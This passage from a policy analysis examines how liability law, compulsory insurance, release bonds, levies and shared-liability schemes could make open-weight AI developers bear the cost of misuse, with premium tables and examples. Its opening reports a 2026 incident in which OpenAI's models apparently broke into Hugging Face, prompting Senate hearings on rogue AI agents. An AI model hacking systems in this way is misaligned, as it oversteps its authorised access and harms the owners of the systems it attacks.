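After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026 (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). At the hearing, Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for legislation that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley wants developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for companies that use advanced models as well as those that make them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

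By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If Congress did not pass it before the session ended in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The bill's effect on open-weight developers would depend on how it defined an agent's developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the models and was running them. With open weights, one company may publish the model, a volunteer may write the software that lets it act on a computer, and a criminal may run the resulting agent. If only the volunteer counted as the agent's developer, the publisher's liability would stay much as it is now. If the publisher counted too, it could be liable under the bill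 even when someone else had removed the model's safeguards.

A House Democrat has also circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This would help victims who know which model injured them, but victims of open-weight misuse would still need evidence of which model was used.

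### Developers and releases beyond the courts' reach

An American judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no American assets. Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so American victims might have to sue in China or persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment. Chinese law is not necessarily more lenient. Shavell notes that China's tort statute, which took effect in 2010, had a chapter on strict liability for ultra-hazardous activities. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would count publishing a model as such an activity, and a foreign lawsuit is expensive for someone who has lost a few thousand dollars.

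Some foreign developers have exposed themselves to American courts by doing business in the United States. Victims who won a case against Moonshot, for example, could try to seize the revenue from its K3 agreements with American hosts. Stricter liability would make such agreements less attractive. A developer could avoid the risk by giving up the American revenue and letting anyone host its model for free. The weights would then be as available as before, but victims would have no American revenue to seize.

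American hosts are easier to sue than foreign developers. Ramakrishnan notes that products liability can extend to every company in a defective product's chain of distribution, so a cloud company that offered a foreign model commercially might have to pay for harm the model caused. The company would then have reason to demand safety tests or a promise of reimbursement before offering the model, which could make foreign developers more careful. But much of the extra harm from release occurs when criminals run downloaded weights on private machines, with no host involved.

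Liability could also shift releases from one country to another. Suppose it leads an American developer to withhold a model that would do harm of 100 a year and bring other people benefits of 30 a year, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally good one three months later. The American law has prevented harm of 25 and benefits of 7.5. After that, the harm and benefits occur anyway, and the victims have to pursue a developer that American courts may be unable to reach. If the Chinese model is already public, the law prevents almost no harm.

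That last situation is close to the present one, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of the leading American open-weight model. American liability would therefore apply most effectively to developers whose releases add less to what people can already download, at least in general ability. Liability could matter more for specialised models. Stability AI is already defending itself in a California court, and if stricter liability led companies like it to keep sexual images of children out of their training data, language models released abroad would not undo that gain.

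## Whether insurance or payment in advance would close the gap

A court can make a developer pay only after someone has suffered harm, perhaps years after the release. Insurance brings part of that cost forward. If a developer must buy a liability policy before it can publish a model's weights, it pays a premium up front for a loss that may never happen. The insurer can also refuse to cover the release until the developer has tested the model or filtered its training data.

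### How a premium could change the decision

The developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of harm chose a basic safety regime because it could lose no more than its assets. Suppose the law requires it to buy insurance. The insurer can see which safety regime the developer uses and charges a premium equal to the expected payout. A disaster would exceed the policy limit, so the developer would still lose its $5 billion. The table gives the developer's total expected cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold.

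| Safety regime | Price of regime | No insurance | $2 billion policy | $20 billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 140 | 500 |
| Basic | 10 | **60** | **80** | 260 |
| Advanced | 50 | 75 | 85 | **175** |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 205 | 207 | 225 |

With a $20 billion policy, the developer chooses the advanced regime, and needs $175 million in extra profit to make release worthwhile, instead of $60 million. A $2 billion policy raises its costs but doesn't change its choice. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, only with more than $32.5 billion of cover.

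These results hold only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it charges both the same premium, safety work no longer saves the developer anything on insurance, and the developer goes back to the basic regime. The incentive is even weaker when the policy covers a disaster in full. If the model could do only $20 billion of harm, an uninsured developer would still choose the basic regime to protect its assets, but one with a $20 billion policy at a fixed premium would have no financial reason to do any safety work. This weakening of the incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard.

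Insurance also does little where liability is absent, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a release does harm of 100 and courts would make the developer pay 5, the insurer bases its premium on 5. The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), raises this objection to the idea that insurance alone would lead AI companies to bear their costs. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million, so the law adds little to what a harmful release could cost a developer.

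Potential victims can insure themselves instead, which spreads the cost among them. Ana's hospital may have a cyber policy that pays to restore its systems, but the hospital pays the premiums. The developer pays nothing unless the hospital's insurer can recover the money from it, and the insurer needs the same evidence as any other claimant to do that.

### Why a weight release is hard to insure

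*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a list that Baruch Berliner published in 1982 into six conditions for an insurable risk, and applies them to risks such as false answers from a chatbot. The risk from publishing a capable model's weights meets few of these conditions.

| Condition | Does a weight release meet it? |
|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Partly. The insurer cannot predict attacks, but attackers choose when to strike. |
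| The insurer can estimate how likely and how large losses are | Poorly. Tests can measure a model's abilities but not how many people will misuse them. |
| Losses are independent of each other | No. One flaw can lead to many claims. |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Only if the policy sets one. |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Probably for a small translation model, but less likely for a model that could help cause a disaster. |
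| Nobody causes the loss on purpose, and insurance does not make the policyholder careless | Partly. The developer rarely intends harm, but criminals do, and moral hazard remains. |

Independence matters because it keeps an insurer's total claims close to the average each year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the claims are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If instead all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw harms every one of them in the same year, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it owes $1 billion if the flaw causes that harm.

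Hosted models create this problem too, because three companies supply more than 80% of the models businesses use, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that businesses could reduce the danger by spreading their work across many open models. But a flaw in an open model can last longer than one in a hosted model, because every user has to replace its own copy.

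Linked claims also cause disputes about policy limits. Suppose criminals use one derivative model in 300 attacks that each do $1 million of damage, and the original developer's policy pays at most $50 million per event. If a court treats the attacks as one event, the insurer owes $50 million. If it treats them as 300 events, the insurer could owe $300 million, unless the policy also has a lower overall limit. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

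An insurer usually learns about a policyholder over time and raises the premium or adds conditions when the risk grows. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its insurer can demand restrictions before renewing the policy. Once a model's weights are public, the insurer can influence only the developer's next release. The developer could stop paying after the first year, even though people will go on using the copies. An insurer would therefore have to charge once, at publication, for harm over the model's whole useful life. Insurers have a poor record with long-lasting risks. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to very expensive lawsuits decades later.

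Trout and colleagues propose calculating a premium by multiplying the likely size of a loss by its probability and the amount of use. The insurer would then adjust the result for the type of system, the industry and the risk of linked claims, and add a profit margin. They would measure use with data from the companies that host models, but no such data exist for copies on private machines.

They also say insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, partly because insurance can attract criminals. Kidnappers, for example, may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom. This hardly applies to open weights, since a criminal choosing a model does not care whether its developer has insurance. A stronger reason is that criminals change their methods, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones.

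### Trout's case for a narrow compulsory scheme

Insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard the policy creates. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that this is most likely where companies would otherwise take far too little care, which may be because they couldn't pay for a disaster, are racing for market share, are overconfident or expect a government rescue. Insurers also work harder at prevention when they have a few large customers rather than thousands of small ones.

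Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Insurance appears to have reduced harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it sometimes made matters worse or helped only a little.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool formed by insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Insurers would have less opportunity to do this with an open-weight model, which the developer publishes once, than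 with a reactor that runs for decades under inspection.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier of AI. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, including biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that it owns, because its own money would still be covering the losses.

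Few insurers would offer such policies voluntarily. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies form a joint pool. A mutual can return surplus to its members and borrow their engineers, and all its members benefit from research that makes claims less likely. Trout expects much less from a broad scheme with limits of about $100 million, under which insurers would mostly wait to see what claims came in.

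Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would benefit from more demand for it. The company did not fund the paper.

The proposal fits large closed developers better than those that publish weights. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects cover much above $500 million to be scarce. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout thinks the major developers can afford high premiums, but Moonshot, which publishes weights, had annual recurring revenue of only about $300 million in mid-June 2026.

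It is also unclear whether open-weight developers would count as frontier developers, since their best models are about three months behind in general ability. Trout and colleagues' later report uses a broader definition that includes models up to about a year behind. If open-weight developers did have to join a mutual, most of the other members might be companies that sell hosted access. These companies would know a great deal about the risks, but they would also gain if the mutual made release expensive for their rivals.

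The cover may also be too small. In the example above, a $2 billion policy does not lead the developer to choose a better safety regime. Trout's argument therefore depends heavily on the insurer requiring precautions, not just charging a premium. It also depends on the liability rules. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the standards of its industry, so a single insurer for the whole industry can save money by keeping those standards low. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability for such catastrophes.

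### The sceptical case from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. As Trout recounts their argument, cyber insurers have found it hard to measure how well a company protects itself, so they base premiums largely on crude facts such as its size and industry. The problem is likely to be worse in AI, which is newer and changes faster. If insurers do cover catastrophes, they may add so many exclusions that the policies pay for little.

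An insurer can also save money by making claims less likely to succeed, without preventing harm. Trout cites examples from Schwarcz and Wolff in cyber insurance, where legal manoeuvring has sometimes been cheaper than better security. Trout and colleagues add that companies sometimes suppress the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer might prefer a developer to keep few records of what its model can do, which would strengthen the developer's existing incentive not to test it.

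Trout replies that insurers can require specific precautions even when they cannot price them exactly. Cyber insurers have required customers to use a second proof of identity at login. The market as a whole has also coped with large attacks. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Losses then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic. Trout accepts that exclusions helped keep the business profitable, and that these totals do not show that insurers priced individual companies' risk correctly.

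Trout also replies that even a crude premium discourages companies from doing too much of something risky. This matters for open weights, because the main decision is whether to release at all. But crude measures that work for other businesses, such as revenue, work badly here. A small company with little revenue can publish a model that millions of people download, and its premium would be far too low. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is therefore stronger for open weights than for hosted models.

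### What insurers sell now

Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies written without AI in mind. Insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, a standard form has allowed American insurers to remove generative AI from general liability policies, which ordinarily cover bodily injury. A developer whose policy includes this exclusion would probably not be covered for Ana's claim. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage related to AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

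A small market in AI insurance is developing alongside these exclusions. Start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo, Vouch and AIUC are competing in it, according to an AIUC employee's post for the Institute for Law & AI. Leung and colleagues catalogued 14 AI products and extensions, six older types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. The new products cover losses such as false answers, copyright claims, declining accuracy and the cost of responding to a deepfake.

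Leung and colleagues do not describe any of the 26 items as covering harm from publishing weights. They relied mainly on public descriptions, so they may have missed a policy that a developer negotiated privately.

The new insurance products do not closely match the harms AI causes. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, which found that deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem. Only three products explicitly covered it, while seven covered declining accuracy, for which the study found no incidents.

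Insurers also often refuse to pay companies that build on open models for failures that began in the underlying model, because they want to limit linked claims. It can be hard to establish whether the model or the company's own changes caused a loss. Public weights make this easier because an investigator can run the original model without those changes and compare the results.

AI policies cover up to about $50 million, one fortieth of the minimum that Trout proposes. Private insurers could in principle cover much more. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage across several policies. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty, and would cover almost nothing above $50 billion. Many contributors to their report work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial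 interest in this market growing but also know what it can supply.

### A premium for one release

An insurer asked to cover a single release would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the policy lasts one year and covers only a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. Let p be the chance that the release leads to such a disaster during the year, and q the chance that victims then trace it to the developer and win in court. If K is the policy limit and m is the share of the premium that goes on expenses and profit, then

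premium = p × q × K / (1 − m)

The table's values for q (0.5) and m (0.3) are assumptions. No private insurer could provide the $100 billion policy, but it gives an idea of what full cover would cost.

| Yearly chance of disaster, p | Premium, $2 billion limit | Premium, $100 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $14,000 | $0.7 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $140,000 | $7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.4 million | $71 million |
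| 1 in 100 | $14 million | $714 million |

The premium varies by a factor of 1,000 across the range of p, and nobody has the evidence to choose one row with confidence. Two competent underwriters could easily differ by a factor of 10, which could be enough to decide whether the model is released. Suppose the developer expects an extra profit of $40 million from release. With full cover, it would publish the model if the insurer put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, but not at 1 in 1,000.

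The premium for the $2 billion policy is too low in every row to stop this release. The policy covers only one fiftieth of the harm, so the premium reflects little of society's losses from a disaster.

Actual quotes would probably be much higher, because insurers must also hold enough money to pay a claim. If an insurer had to set aside the whole $2 billion, and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, that alone would add $100 million a year to the cost of expected claims. An insurer with many unrelated risks could set aside less. This expense may help explain the 6% to 10% rates that insurers mentioned to Trout. It also weakens the developer's incentive to take care, because reducing the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would save only about 1% of a premium at those rates.

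Insurers could price everyday misuse more reliably. If such misuse does $100 million of harm a year and victims recover 5% of that, the premium would be about $7 million, and a few years of claims would show whether the estimate was right. But Trout's scheme leaves out small, frequent losses, and with only 5% recovered, most of the harm would still fall on others.

### Pools, bonds, levies and shared liability

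Governments have other ways to make developers pay in advance or to guarantee that money is available for victims. The table compares four of them.

| Arrangement | Who sets the price | Does it reach free releases? | Does it reach foreign releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool modelled on nuclear insurance | Insurers set premiums, and the legislature sets the required cover | Yes, if the law requires cover before publication | Only if the developer does business in the country |
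| Release bond | A regulator, before publication | Yes, but many small developers could not afford it | Only if the developer does business in the country |
| Levy paid into a victims' fund | The legislature | Yes, if it does not depend on sales | Partly, through domestic hosting companies |
| Liability shared among developers | Courts set the damages, and the law divides them | Yes, if the developer belongs to the scheme | Only if other members pay for foreign developers |

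#### Nuclear pools

The United States divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers, according to Trout and colleagues. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together about the next $13 billion, and the government the rest. Under the same system, AI companies and their insurers would pay less than 7% of the cost of a $200 billion disaster. This system guarantees compensation but leaves taxpayers with most of the cost of the largest disasters.

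Compulsory insurance works for nuclear reactors partly because nobody can build one in secret, so the government can refuse a licence to an uninsured operator. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights can publish them. A government could require hosting sites to ask for proof of insurance, which would affect foreign developers too, but a developer could avoid those sites by releasing the weights through BitTorrent, which Mistral AI has used.

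#### Release bonds

A release bond would be a deposit that a developer makes before publishing a model and loses if the model causes harm. Mining companies post similar bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. A $100 million deposit, held for five years, would cost a company that could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money about $50 million, even if no harm occurred. Victims could still claim the deposit if the developer went bankrupt or left the country. The bond would solve only the problem of a developer that cannot pay, because victims would still have to trace the harm to the model first.

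The regulator would also have to decide when to return the money. A mining company can get its money back once it has restored the land, but people can misuse a model for as long as copies exist.

Investors in a catastrophe bond provide money and lose it if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has issued one for failures of widely used AI models because there is no agreed event that would trigger payment. For open weights, the parties might also disagree about which model the attacker had used.

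#### Levies and victims' funds

The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A similar fund for AI could compensate people who know that a criminal used AI but cannot identify the model. It would therefore help many victims whom liability and insurance leave out.

A fixed levy gives developers no reason to be careful, because they pay the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Trout expects this kind of fund to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers it reasonable only alongside strict regulation. There is also no obvious unit to charge for, as there is with a barrel of oil. A levy on sales would miss free downloads, and a levy on the computing power used for training would be as high for a harmless model as for a dangerous one of the same size. A government could collect a levy from American companies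 that host Kimi K3, but not from someone who runs it at home.

Trout suggests that the government insure developers against possible disasters too large for private insurers, and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Like a tax on expected harm, this would avoid the problem of tracing harm to its source, but the premium would depend heavily on officials' estimate of how likely a disaster is.

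#### Shared liability

Under a shared scheme, the developer responsible for a disaster would pay what it could and other developers would pay the rest. If the developer with $5 billion in assets caused $200 billion of harm, ten others would owe $19.5 billion each. The responsible developer would still lose only $5 billion, so its incentives would barely change. But the other ten would have a strong reason to inspect its work or stop it from publishing.

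That pressure could prevent beneficial releases as well as dangerous ones, because the other developers would share the costs but not the benefits. They would also have little influence over a foreign company outside the scheme. Either they would have to pay for harm caused by that company's releases, or the victims would get nothing from the scheme.
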